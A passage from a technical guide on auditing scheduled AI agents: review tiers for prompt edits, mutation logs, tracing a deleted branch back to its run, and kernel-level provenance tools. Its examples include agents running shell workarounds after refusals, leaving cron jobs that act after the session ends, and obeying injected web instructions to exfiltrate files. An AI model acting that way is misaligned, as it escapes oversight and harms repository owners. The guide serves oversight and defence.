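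The nightly job has to edit package manifests because they list the library versions. The team should exempt only the manifests the job needs to edit, since the broader `allowed` setting would also lift the restriction for the other protected files, including the agent's own instructions. As a middle option, GitHub can turn a change to a protected file into an issue, where a person can apply or reject it.

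The nightly agent could also find updates for the GitHub actions that run its own workflow. GitHub tells users not to merge these updates when Dependabot, its dependency-update service, proposes them, because the workflow compiler must choose matching versions. The agent's prompt should exclude them too.

Khelifi and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in `dotnet/runtime`, the repository for the .NET runtime and its core libraries. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failures in automated tests and files issues. Another agent reads those issues and tries to fix the failures. Each day, a feedback agent reviews their work and the maintainers' comments, then opens a draft pull request with proposed edits to the other agents' instructions.

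In one case, the repair agent's proposed change to a platform-specific cryptography test was rejected. In response, the feedback agent proposed a rule to send such cases to the people responsible for that code. An automated push failed, so the system saved the proposal as an issue. The project then implemented the rule through a reviewed pull request, merged on 29 July 2026.

This is a promising use of an agent to improve a trigger, because the agent proposes a specific lesson from earlier runs and a person decides whether to adopt it. Approving this rule carried little risk because it reduced what the repair agent would attempt. A proposal to let the repair agent change more tests would warrant closer review, especially if outsiders could influence the comments that the feedback agent reads.

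### Speed and risk tiers

Review takes time, and authors usually need several attempts to write a good prompt, adjusting the wording after watching a few runs. In the study's median project, the lines added or deleted in the first month equaled 31.2% of the total length of its workflow files, falling to 5.6% in the second month.

The 8,575 changes across 43 repositories over four months average about 50 per repository per month, though a few very active repositories may account for many of them. At ten minutes per change, review would take more than eight hours a month for each repository. Reviewers may then start approving edits without reading them, and impatient authors may resort to shadow agents.

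Waiting for approval often does less harm than people expect. If Dana waits a day, the nightly job runs once more with its old prompt. The triage job labels about 20 more issues under the old rules, and a maintainer can correct those labels later.

The team can reduce the work further by matching the review to the risk. Sorting edits by length would be a mistake, because Dana's one-line change would count as trivial. It is better to sort them by what the agent could do after the change:

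| Change | Required before it applies |
|---|---|
| Pause a trigger, remove access or lower a limit | One maintainer's decision |
| Edit the triage prompt | The author's own check, followed by a weekly review |
| Edit the nightly prompt, model, timing or shared instructions | Tests and another maintainer's approval |
| Add a credential, write permission, network address or an event that strangers can cause | Tests and approval by two people, including someone responsible for security |

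Teams can change the triage prompt quickly because the settings let the agent add only two labels from a short list and one comment, whatever the prompt says. Tight permissions therefore save reviewers' time as well as limiting damage. If someone later lets that agent edit code, its prompt should move to the stricter review tier.

Authors can still experiment with the nightly prompt in a disposable repository, and only the version they want to use on the real one needs approval. Software can assign most settings changes to the right tier by checking which lines changed. It can't reliably tell a spelling correction in the prompt from an edit like Dana's, so every live change to the nightly prompt should go to another maintainer for approval.

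## Recording every change to a trigger

Approval rules don't help if someone can save an edit without approval. Suppose a team runs its nightly job from a product with a web form and an API. At 01:50 somebody uses Dana's API key to change the prompt, the agent runs at 02:00, and at 02:10 the same key restores the old wording. At 09:00 the team sees the approved prompt on the settings page. The settings backups taken the midnight before and the midnight after the run also contain the approved prompt.

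Copying the settings more often helps only a little. The altered prompt existed for 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so one copy a day at a random time has a 1.4% chance of catching it, and hourly copies have a one-in-three chance. Even a copy that caught the change wouldn't show who made it. GitHub's *Audit repository Copilot cloud agent configuration via the REST API* (2026) describes an API with the same limit. It returns an agent's tools, outside connections and firewall settings at the time of the request, which is a quick way to find badly configured repositories but doesn't show earlier settings.

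Some products save the exact prompt with each run, so the run's files might contain the altered wording, but they wouldn't show who altered it. A mutation log would record who made the change, even if the change is later reversed.

### The record for one edit

For the edit at 01:50, the log should gain a record like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | API key `key-dana-laptop` |
| Delegating person | `dana` |
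| Action | `trigger.update` |
| Object | `nightly-updates`, rule for failing tests |
| Old value | leave the library at its old version |
| New value | fix the test |
| Time | 2026-12-01 01:50:14 UTC |
| Request identifier | `req-5c1e` |
| Approval reference | none |

The record needs both an actor and a person because a key can be stolen. *Audit humans and agents* (Kaske, 2026) describes how openstatus, a website-monitoring service, stores the two separately. Investigators use the actor's credential to trace a break-in, and the company uses the person's name to find everything done on their behalf, including through keys and Slack. But openstatus has no separate actor type for agents in general, so if an agent used Dana's key, its edits would look the same as those from her own scripts.

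The request identifier links the records of everything one request did. If a single save changed the prompt and the schedule, both records would have the identifier `req-5c1e`. The web server's log could include the identifier too, and may also contain the sender's network address.

The empty approval reference is the most useful field in this case. An edit to the nightly prompt needs another maintainer's approval, so an automatic rule could detect the empty field and alert someone or block the run ten minutes before it starts. A completed reference also needs checking, and it should point to the exact text the reviewer approved. Otherwise, someone could get approval for harmless wording and save something else.

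### Rebuilding the 02:00 definition

The nightly job's full log might contain four records:

| Revision | Time (UTC) | What changed | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Nov, 10:00 | Whole definition | none | Daily at 02:00; minor updates; leave a library if its tests fail; at most 3 pull requests |
| 2 | 9 Nov, 11:30 | Pull-request limit | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 Dec, 01:50 | Failing tests | leave the library | fix the test |
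| 4 | 1 Dec, 02:10 | Failing tests | fix the test | leave the library |

To find the definition at time t, the team starts with nothing and applies each change saved up to t, in order:

```
definition(t) = apply(c_k, … apply(c_2, apply(c_1, empty)))
```

For 02:00, the last change to apply is revision 3:

```yaml
revision: 3
schedule: "0 2 * * *"
updates: minor
failing_tests: fix the test
max_pull_requests: 5
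```

The team can also work backwards from the current settings. Undoing revision 4 with its old value gives the same result in one step.

Replay requires the full values before and after each change. A record that contains only "prompt updated" gives the team a time and a name but no way to recover the wording. Keeping both versions takes little storage. At about 50 changes a month, the average in the repositories that Khelifi and colleagues studied, saving a 10-kilobyte prompt twice for each change takes about one megabyte a month. The order of the changes must also be certain. Kaske notes that bulk operations can write several records in the same millisecond, so openstatus uses an increasing record number to break ties.

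The old values can also reveal missing records. If revision 3 were missing, replaying the log up to 02:10 would give "leave the library", but revision 4 records the old value as "fix the test". If both revisions were missing, the values would match and this check would not detect the gap. Consecutive revision numbers would expose it after the next edit, unless the person who changed the prompt also bypassed the code that assigns the numbers.

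### Saving the change and its record together

Software that saves a change and then writes the record can crash between the two steps, leaving a change with no record. Reversing the order can leave a record of a change that never happened. A database transaction solves this by making several writes succeed or fail together:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE agent_triggers
   SET failing_tests = 'fix the test', revision = 3
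 WHERE id = 'nightly-updates' AND revision = 2;
INSERT INTO mutation_log
  (actor, person, action, object, old_value, new_value,
   saved_at, request_id, approval)
VALUES
  ('key-dana-laptop', 'dana', 'trigger.update', 'nightly-updates',
   'leave the library at its old version', 'fix the test',
   '2026-12-01T01:50:14Z', 'req-5c1e', NULL);
COMMIT;
```

The condition `revision = 2` prevents the edit from silently overwriting one that a colleague just saved. The software must cancel the transaction if the update changes no row. It should also read the old value from the database, because the editor's browser may show an outdated copy. Paperclip's *Heartbeats & Routines* describes a screen that offers "Overwrite anyway" when two people edit a routine at once. Someone who chooses it may replace text they have never seen, so the record must contain the replaced text as it was in the database.

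If openstatus can't write the log entry, it cancels the change. Kaske's code also requires the old and new values for an update, only the new value for a creation, and only the old value for a deletion. A programmer who omits a required value gets an error while writing the code.

Under this rule, nobody can save an edit when the log's disk is full, not even a maintainer trying to pause a misbehaving agent. The team therefore needs another way to stop the agent, such as revoking its credential at the identity service.

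A transaction also covers only one database. If the company keeps its audit log with another provider, the software should first save the record in the same database as the trigger and then copy it to the audit log, retrying until the copy succeeds.

### Routes that can bypass the log

Before openstatus reorganised its code, its public API, its dashboard and its Slack agent each had their own code for making the same changes. Kaske's team moved all of these writes into one shared package, which also writes the audit record. A trigger usually has at least as many routes:

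| Route | How a record can go missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | A button outside the main form, such as one that replaces a token, uses different code | Send every button through the shared code |
| API | Programmers add logging to the form but forget the API | Use the same code as the form |
| Command line | A command writes straight to the database, as Paperclip's `disable-all` does | Have the command call the API or write its own record |
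| Direct database access | An administrator's SQL statement never reaches the application | Capture changes inside the database |
| The agent's own tools | A tool skips the shared code, or uses a common account that hides which agent made the edit | Give the tool the shared code and the agent's identity |

Audit logs can miss even ordinary updates. Seqera's platform runs data pipelines, and a user posting as Coral reef Lamprey on its feedback site was trying to find out why the code version in saved pipelines kept changing. The audit log recorded when someone created a pipeline but not when someone updated it. Seqera has marked the user's request, *Add the pipeline changes to the audit logs*, as planned.

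A company can catch direct edits with database triggers, which are procedures that the database runs automatically when a row changes. These are unrelated to the triggers that start agents. Trusted Health publishes IronTrail, a tool that works this way in Postgres databases. It records changes made through raw SQL, maintenance scripts and agent tools, as well as those made by the application.

With this method, the database may record only the application's shared account. Unless the application passes Dana's identity and the request identifier with each change, the record will be complete but nearly useless for finding who made the edit. It makes sense to use both methods, with the shared code supplying the context and the database recording changes that bypass that code. Neither method stops a database administrator who can disable the procedure.

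Agents will probably use the last route more often. GitHub has added a feature that lets Copilot automations, its newer product for scheduled and event-driven agents, propose improvements to themselves. If Dana accepts such a proposal, the record should name the agent as the writer and Dana as the approver, so that the agent's wording isn't mistaken for hers.

If a trigger's definition is stored in Git, the commit history provides much of this record. It keeps the old and new text even after the change is reversed. But the author's computer supplies the name and time in a commit, so the team should rely on the code host's record of who merged the change and when. A commit dated 17:00 could reach the main branch at 01:55. Git also doesn't record settings stored outside the files, such as the broad token that GitHub's agent workflows pick up automatically.

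### Storing the revision with each run

Replaying the log by time is harder if a run starts late. If the 02:00 job begins at 02:04 and somebody saved an edit at 02:02, you can't tell from the schedule alone which version of the trigger the agent used. Each run should therefore store the trigger's revision number.

Paperclip's *Create a routine that runs daily* describes this design. Every edit creates a new revision, and each run stores the `routine_revision_id` of the revision in force when the run was dispatched. Runs already in progress keep their original settings. In the example, a 12-minute run that began at 02:00 would follow the altered prompt until 02:12, even though someone restored the old wording at 02:10.

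A revision is a complete copy of the definition, so people can read it without replaying earlier changes. Tape's *Revisions*, the documentation for another automation product, describes saving an unchangeable copy of the settings, including the trigger, at every edit. Revisions work best alongside a mutation log. Tape's sample revision, for example, has the time and all the settings but not the editor's name. Wagtail's *Audit log*, from the documentation for a website publishing system, cautions that its audit log doesn't replace revisions.

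A person who starts a Paperclip run by hand can override its variables, project or agent without editing the routine, so the revision identifier doesn't capture everything that affected the run. The run's record also has to include those choices, and Paperclip does keep the payload. But the fields Paperclip lists for its run-history API don't include the revision identifier, so an investigator may have to look for it in the database.

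If a routine fires while an earlier run's issue is still open, Paperclip by default links the new run to that issue instead of creating another. The new run may then point to revision 3 while the agent works from instructions written under revision 2. The `coalescedIntoRunId` field identifies the earlier run, whose revision is probably the relevant one.

The routine's revision covers only the routine. Paperclip and Microsoft Foundry define the agent separately, so each run's record should also include the agent's revision and the exact version of any shared instruction file.

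### What four platforms record

Copilot automations run only in private and internal repositories, according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*. They can change code, open pull requests and update issues, according to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). For the agents' actions, GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists a session identifier and the person who initiated the event, but it doesn't describe an event for someone editing the automation's prompt or schedule.

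In *Activity Log*, Paperclip promises a permanent record of every change, including old and new values. Microsoft publishes an event list for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists 645 types of event that customers can retrieve from its records.

| Platform | Record of a trigger edit | Old and new values |
|---|---|---|
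| Paperclip | Edits, pauses, trigger changes and secret rotations, listed for each routine | Yes, according to the general log format |
| GitHub Copilot automations | No edit event on the page about agent events | Not described for automations |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | No event named for triggers; general events cover changes to agents and their components | "Details" of the updated properties |
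| Anthropic | Updates and pauses of agent deployments on its developer platform; no described event for editing a Claude Code scheduled task | For some other settings |

Going by its documentation, Paperclip comes closest to the layout above, but the documented record fields don't include a delegating person, a request identifier or an approval reference. According to its general log page, every mutation is logged, but routines aren't among the page's examples, so a team should test this by editing a routine before relying on the claim.

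GitHub can record more detail elsewhere in its audit logs. *Audit log events for your organization* lists common fields that include the actor, a request identifier, a token identifier and whether the actor was an agent. *Audit log events for your enterprise* includes an event for audit-log streaming that has paired fields for old and new values, such as `old_s3_bucket` and `new_s3_bucket`. Paired fields would also work well for recording changes to an automation's schedule or prompt.

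Microsoft lists separate Copilot Studio events for changes to an agent's name, icon and authentication, but only a general `BotComponentUpdate` event for changes to its components. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, a user reports that changing authentication settings logged an icon update instead. This was one person's test, but a more careful investigation also found problems.

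In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, changed a Copilot Studio agent's authentication and logging settings, then shared and published the agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the four expected log events hadn't appeared after 24 hours. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation logging, published it and extracted its data anonymously. Neither the changes nor the conversations would have produced the expected records.

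Microsoft fixed the four events by 5 October, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again. In March 2026 the events for authentication and logging settings still appeared only sometimes, and Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A vendor's list of logged events therefore needs repeated testing. The example team could make one harmless change through each route every month and check that each produces the right record. A single test at adoption would have missed the November failure.

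Anthropic's unusually long list covers changes to agents, stored memories, credentials and default models as well as deployments. A change to the default model might affect a trigger even though the record names the organisation and not the trigger. An investigator who searches only for the trigger's identifier would miss that record.

Customers also have to enable the Compliance API before recording starts, and earlier activity isn't available, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* adds that switching the API off stops most later activity from being recorded but is itself recorded, so the log at least shows where the gap begins.

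Copying these records to another system can also create gaps. Anthropic warns that a program that requests only events newer than the last one it received will skip any that arrive late. It could miss a 01:50 edit that became available after the 02:10 reversal, for example. The program should regularly request an overlapping period and discard duplicates.

### Secrets in old and new values

A log that copies old and new values in full will also copy any passwords among them. If Dana replaces a registry token in a plain settings field, the record contains both tokens, and the old one may still work. The tokens may also reach other systems. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns that logs usually move on to other storage and analysis systems, each with its own access rules and retention period.

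The log should record a reference to the secret and its version, such as `registry-token, version 3 → version 4`. Similarly, for changes to connections with customers' own GitHub servers, Anthropic records the old and new values of ordinary settings but only whether a secret was replaced. GitHub's event for log streaming has a `secrets_updated` field, presumably for the same purpose.

Version numbers don't show whether somebody restored an old secret under a new number. A keyed fingerprint of each secret, made with the same HMAC method that protects webhooks, lets investigators compare two secrets without storing either in the log. A plain hash is less safe because someone who steals the log can test guesses against it.

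Paperclip lets a routine refer to a stored secret or hold the value as plain text. If the reference is set to `latest` and someone replaces the secret, future runs use the new one without an edit to the routine. This makes rotation easy, but two runs with the same routine revision number can then use different credentials. Each run should therefore record which version of the secret it received.

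People will still paste keys into prompts. When they do, the team needs to replace the exposed key first, because deleting it from one copy of the log leaves it in the others. A useful model for the cleanup is Anthropic's handling of agent memory, where an administrator can remove the contents of an old version, but the history still shows that the version existed and a new event records the removal.

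### What a mutation log leaves out

A log that records only changes won't show who opened the nightly prompt or exported its settings. Reads matter because some of the attackers Nakibly and Babo found had studied the target agent's tools before writing their hidden instructions. Recording every read produces far more entries, most of them dull. Anthropic records views of chats and projects but no longer records when people open design projects.

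Failed edits also disappear, partly because when the database cancels a refused change, it cancels the record written in the same transaction. The software has to record the refusal separately, after the cancellation. *Audit Trail*, the documentation for the Trinity agent platform, describes this kind of record for an agent's tool calls. A refused call is marked `denied: true` and given a reason, which distinguishes it from a call that failed because of an error. If six attempts to edit the nightly job were refused at 01:40, a successful edit at 01:50 would deserve a close look.

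An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody edits the trigger, because of new release notes, the agent's own saved notes or an update to the model that leaves its name unchanged. Even a complete log of trigger edits would miss these changes. To detect them, the team has to save each run's inputs as well as its settings, including the exact model version if the provider reveals it, the repository commit, the memory files and the text of any outside page the agent read.

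## Tracing an action back to the run and the trigger

At 09:00 on 1 December, a maintainer finds that the branch `legacy-tests`, which held two weeks of unmerged work, is gone. The nightly agent is the obvious suspect. Ideally, its token would have let it create branches but not delete them, but GitHub's usual permission to push code covers both. A colleague or another job could also have deleted the branch, so the team should start from the deletion and work backwards. If it starts from the agent's trace, it may find a plausible command and stop looking.

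### From the branch to the approver

Each step depends on a correlation identifier, a value that two records have in common:

| Step | What joins the records | What the team loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing branch to service log | Repository and branch name | The time of the deletion and the account behind it |
| Service log to credential | Hash of the token | Which of the account's tokens made the request |
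| Credential to tool call | Request identifier, or the time and text of the command | Which of the run's commands deleted the branch |
| Tool call to run | Session identifier | The prompt and the other steps around the command |
| Run to payload | Delivery identifier | The text that arrived with the event |
| Run to trigger definition | Revision number | The instructions in force during the run |
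| Revision to approver | Approval reference | Whether anyone else agreed to those instructions |

Finding the account responsible is usually easy. GitHub's activity view for a repository lists branch deletions and the account behind each one, and anyone who can read the repository can see it. Here it lists a deletion by `dependency-agent` at 02:07. The audit log has more detail, but customers on the Free and Team plans can't see Git events there. An organisation that isn't part of an enterprise can see only the last seven days of them.

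The team can get from the account to the credential with the `hashed_token` field, which GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* defines as the SHA-256 hash of the token. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced such hashes for Git activity. A token always produces the same hash, so the identity service can record the hash of each token it issues with the run that requested it. The team can then look up the hash from 02:07 to find the run.

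Tracing an action by its token hash works best when every run gets a fresh token. If four jobs share a standing token, the hash only narrows the search to those four. A gateway that renews tokens during a run produces several hashes for that run and has to record them all.

Finding the exact tool call is harder. GitHub's audit entries include a request identifier, but an ordinary `git push` doesn't print it, so the agent's log probably won't contain it. The team has to look for a command such as `git push origin --delete legacy-tests` at about 02:07, but Claude Code's exported telemetry leaves out the command's text by default, according to Anthropic. Unless an administrator has turned on tool details, the team will learn only that a shell command ran at that time, how long it took and whether it succeeded.

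Some of the most convenient links from an action back to its run depend on commits. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each commit by Copilot's coding agent includes a link to the session's logs. Deleting a branch creates no commit, so it leaves no such link. It also makes any links in the branch's own commits harder to find.

GitHub's audit entries for Copilot agents can include an `agent_session_id`, which links the deletion directly to the session. Owners can filter the last 180 days of agent activity. Some enterprise customers can also export the prompts, responses and tool calls, as described in GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026).

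In Claude Code's telemetry, `tool_use_id` identifies a single tool call, `prompt.id` groups everything that followed one prompt, and `session.id` identifies the session. Cloud sessions also have an identifier that leads to the transcript's web address. Anthropic warns that the fields that match telemetry to individual transcript entries can change with any release, so the team should test its search script after each update.

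The nightly run has no payload. For a triage run, the relay receives GitHub's delivery identifier with the event, then gets a session identifier when it calls Claude Code's API trigger. It should store both identifiers with the payload because, according to GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries*, administrators can look up a delivery for only three days. If an issue is opened at 02:00 on Friday, its payload is no longer available after 02:00 on Monday, before anyone is at work. The issue may still be online, but its author could have edited it.

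The run's record lists revision 3 of the trigger. According to the mutation log, that revision was saved with Dana's API key at 01:50 and has no approval reference. The team now knows that the agent was following unapproved instructions, and needs to ask Dana about her key. The team doesn't yet know why an instruction to fix a test ended with a deleted branch.

### Run labels and partial trails

A Claude Code run can appear as "Succeeded" in the run history even if it deleted the wrong branch or did none of its work. Anthropic directs users to the transcript to check for blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished work.

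A run's status can also change later. If Dana archives a successful run's session to tidy her list, the run becomes "Cancelled". If a session was archived before its run started, the run counts as "Failed". A search for failed runs would therefore miss the deletion, and a search for cancelled runs could return jobs that finished normally. Dana can also delete a run's session.

Claude Tag has a wider gap, as Anthropic acknowledges that it has "no per-action log of every task and who asked". Claude's commits and pull requests link back to the Slack thread where the work began, but a branch deletion doesn't. The telemetry doesn't reliably identify the person either, because Claude works in channels under an identity that the whole organisation shares. Enterprise customers with the Compliance API can search session transcripts. Other customers would have to look through Slack for a conversation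 from about the right time.

Claude Tag's export of network events is "best effort", so some requests leave no entry. An entry for GitHub at 02:07 would be good evidence that Claude contacted GitHub, but a missing entry wouldn't rule it out. Anthropic advises checking the connected service's own log too.

Telemetry from agents built with Anthropic's software kit can have gaps for more ordinary reasons. It is off by default, and Anthropic notes that an agent keeps running normally if its records can't reach the collecting server. The software sends traces and logs every five seconds and loses any unsent records if something kills the process. If a time limit stopped the agent just after it deleted the branch, the lost records could include the deletion.

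### Five conditions for an audit

A log can have thousands of entries and still not answer the team's questions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what the records need to contain. They write the result of an audit as five parts:

```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)
```

Each part depends on a different condition:

| Part of the result | Condition | What the deleted branch requires |
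|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | The full command and its result |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Any retries, refusals and approvals around the command |
| ν, whether the action complied | Policy checkability | Every field needed to test the deletion against the team's rules |
| r, who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | A chain from the command back to the person or key that set it in motion |
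| σ, protection of the records | Evidence integrity | A way to detect altered records |

The framework measures whether a record of an action exists separately from whether it has enough detail to reconstruct the action. Suppose the nightly run made 40 relevant tool calls, and reconstructing each one requires four fields: tool, time, arguments and result. A log that lists only the tool and time for all 40 calls has 100% action coverage (40/40) but 50% record fidelity (2/4). The deletion appears in that log only as "Bash, 02:07".

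Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect. The agent might have tried to delete the branch through a GitHub tool, been refused, and then used a shell command. A log of successful calls would show only the shell command, so the workaround would look like a first attempt. Claude Code records refusals as decision events and produces no result event for them, so a team that exports only results would miss the refused attempt.

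Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions, though they don't formally prove the list is complete. They leave each organisation to set its own thresholds and give no guidance on what fidelity is good enough. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, this team should probably insist on all four fields.

### A rule that the records can't decide

The framework's most useful result concerns rules that a program can check. Let F be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let L be the log:

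```
If some field f in F is absent from every record
that could help decide π, then π(L) = ⊥
```

The symbol ⊥ stands for "undecidable", meaning that the records show neither compliance nor a violation. The proof is that the rule can't be decided without every field in F, and the log doesn't contain f.

The example team requires a second maintainer to approve any instructions a nightly run uses. To check that a run followed this rule, the team needs the run's revision number, the identity of whoever saved that revision, and the approval reference.

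| What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Revision 3, saved with Dana's key, approved by a colleague | Complied |
| Revision 3, saved with Dana's key, approval field empty | Violated |
| Revision 3, saved with Dana's key, no approval field in the log's design | Undecidable |

Recording more events of the same kind won't help in the last case. Adding the field on 2 December won't show what happened on 1 December either, unless evidence of the approval survives elsewhere, such as in a pull request.

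Unless the software always records approvals, an empty approval field could mean either that nobody approved the edit or that the software failed to save the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a log may similarly not distinguish a stage of a run that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

They also concede that the proposition isn't deep. As written, it is slightly too strict. If a rule requires both an approval and a successful test, and the log has no field for tests, an edit without approval breaks the rule whatever the test result. The proposition would still class that case as undecidable. It holds only when the log can't settle whether the rule was broken without the missing field.

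There is still good reason to design the log around the rules. Before the first run, the team can list its rules and the fields each one needs, then check that the log records those fields. This won't work for a rule such as "delete a branch only if nobody needs it", which requires judgement. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that software can check mechanically.

### Evidence for the framework

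To support their argument, Nian and colleagues draw on three tools of their own, which cover the periods before, during and after a run.

The first, Agent Audit, scans source code without running it. In six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 security findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept a model's output without checking it. The researchers reason that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

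That is plausible but indirect, because a program can have a security hole and still keep an excellent log. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, a later version of the tool produced 680 findings and then classed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad powers. The false-positive rate for the six projects may be very different, but the 617 findings shouldn't all be treated as confirmed flaws.

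The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It extracts the text from the call's arguments, looks for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers chose. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

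At that speed, checking 40 calls would add about a third of a second to the nightly run. False alarms could delay it far longer. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the nightly job's calls resembled those, it would have a false alarm about every other night, and a call held at 02:07 for a person to review could wait until 09:00. The team would need to tune the rules for its own job first. Aegis also records the immediate caller better than the full chain of people and agents behind it.

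The third tool is for cases where logs are missing. While several agents write a text together, the tool subtly changes the model's choice of words according to secret keys. An auditor who has the key records can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the tool matched 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%.

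In a separate test, the researchers removed every agent's name, and the tool scored 21.5% to 24.5% on identifying agents, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. This result is hard to interpret because a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. However, the other methods' very low scores suggest that the test required more than a single correct guess.

This kind of recovery doesn't help with the deleted branch, because it identifies the author of a surviving text and a deletion leaves none. It could help if two agents had written a pull request together and the team had lost the logs, but only if someone had set up the keys beforehand.

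Nian and colleagues have not yet run a complete audit of one deployed system using all five conditions. Their evidence suggests that recording and checking calls adds acceptable overhead, but it doesn't show how often a team with good records would reach the right answer.

### What happens below the tool call

Suppose the command at 02:07 was `bash cleanup.sh`. A trace would show that the agent ran a script, but perhaps not that the script deleted a branch. GitHub's workflow logs might not show the deletion either, because they contain only what each step prints. According to GitHub, the logs leave out network requests, file changes and background processes that print nothing.

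One remedy is to give each command an identifier that it can include in its records. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes one to shell commands in the variable `TRACEPARENT`. A program that reads this variable can add its steps to the same trace, but a hastily written cleanup script probably won't read it.

Operating-system tracing works even if the script doesn't log its own actions. Programs open files, start other programs and connect to the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, administrators can observe those calls with eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel.

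Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to record an agent's conversation with its model alongside its actions on the machine. Their tool reads the model traffic at the point where the encryption library handles it as plain text. It then links a model response to later system calls using three clues:

- whether the process that made the call descends from the agent's process
- whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response
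- whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the call

If the model's response contained `bash cleanup.sh`, AgentSight could link that response to the new shell and then to the shell's connection to GitHub. A second AI model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly flagged the attack. This shows that the links can work, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Across three programming tasks, each repeated three times, the tool slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

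### When another program does the work later

The clues no longer identify the run if the agent leaves something for another program to execute. Suppose that at 02:05 the agent writes `cleanup.sh` and adds a cron entry to run it at 03:00. The agent's process ends at 02:12, and at 03:00 cron starts the script, which deletes the branch. A token that expired at 02:15 couldn't have authorized the deletion, so the script must have used a longer-lived credential.

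AgentSight would probably miss the connection. Cron started the script, so the script's process doesn't descend from the agent's. The 55-minute delay is also thousands of times longer than the tool's time window. The file name might match, but that wouldn't prove it is the same file.

This risk mainly affects machines that keep running between jobs. GitHub destroys its own hosted machines after each job, along with any cron entries on them.

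In October 2026, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, presented a tool that attaches the link to the file itself. When an agent starts a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the conversation a number. The kernel-level software then passes that number on as a label whenever a labelled process starts another process, writes a file or uses a network connection. For the delayed deletion, it would work like this:

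| Time | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | The agent sends a prompt to the model | The agent's process gets label 57 |
| 02:05 | The agent writes the script and the cron entry | Both files get label 57 |
| 02:12 | The agent's process ends | The files keep label 57 |
| 03:00 | Cron opens its entry and starts the script | The new process takes label 57 from the files |
| 03:00 | The script connects to GitHub | The record of the connection includes label 57 |

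In a harsher version of this case, Bao and colleagues had an agent install a cron job that opened a remote-control connection to an attacker. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model, and its labels linked the later connection to the exchange that produced the script.

In the other test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, and a later session read the file and ran the attacker's command. AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a new label, so the two sessions had different labels, and it linked them by storing a reference from the second label to the first. With such a link, the example team could find that a bad instruction file came from the triage agent a week earlier.

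The researchers measured the slowdown on three tasks, averaging five runs of each:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Study a repository | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compile source code | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentLoupe's runtime overhead averaged 6.7% across the tasks. Even at 8%, a 12-minute nightly run would take about 58 seconds longer, which hardly matters for a run at 02:00.

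Accuracy is a bigger concern, because if a labelled process writes to a log file that many programs open, the label could spread to work unrelated to the agent. AgentLoupe has rules to limit this, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it adds a false link or misses a real one. They also predict from AgentSight's design that it would fail on the two test cases, but they didn't run it on them. Until someone measures the error rates, a label is a strong lead that an investigator should confirm from the files and commands.

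Both tools need administrator access to the machine, which customers of a managed cloud service often lack. They also record decrypted prompts, so their logs can contain secrets and need protection.

AgentLoupe's labels stay in the machine's kernel, so GitHub's entry for the deletion won't contain label 57. The team would still have to match the script's 03:00 connection to that entry by time and token hash. Restarting the machine would presumably erase the labels, so it's important to copy AgentLoupe's records elsewhere before rebooting a machine under investigation.

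## Keeping the records complete and unaltered

The trail from the missing branch to Dana's API key is weak evidence if somebody could have edited the records it depends on. Whoever restored the old prompt at 02:10 was apparently covering their tracks and would have had good reason to change the logs too. Honest people also damage logs, for example by deleting old files to free disk space.

An administrator with enough access can change almost any log, so designers aim for tamper evidence, meaning that a later check reveals the change.

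### Hash chains and signatures

The simplest measure is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions until a set date. This prevents most accidental changes and deletions. But an outsider still has to trust whoever controls the storage, and an auditor who receives a copy of the log can't tell whether someone changed it on the way.

A hash chain lets anyone who has the log check it. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before:

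```
h_i = SHA256(h_(i−1) ‖ i ‖ entry_i)
```

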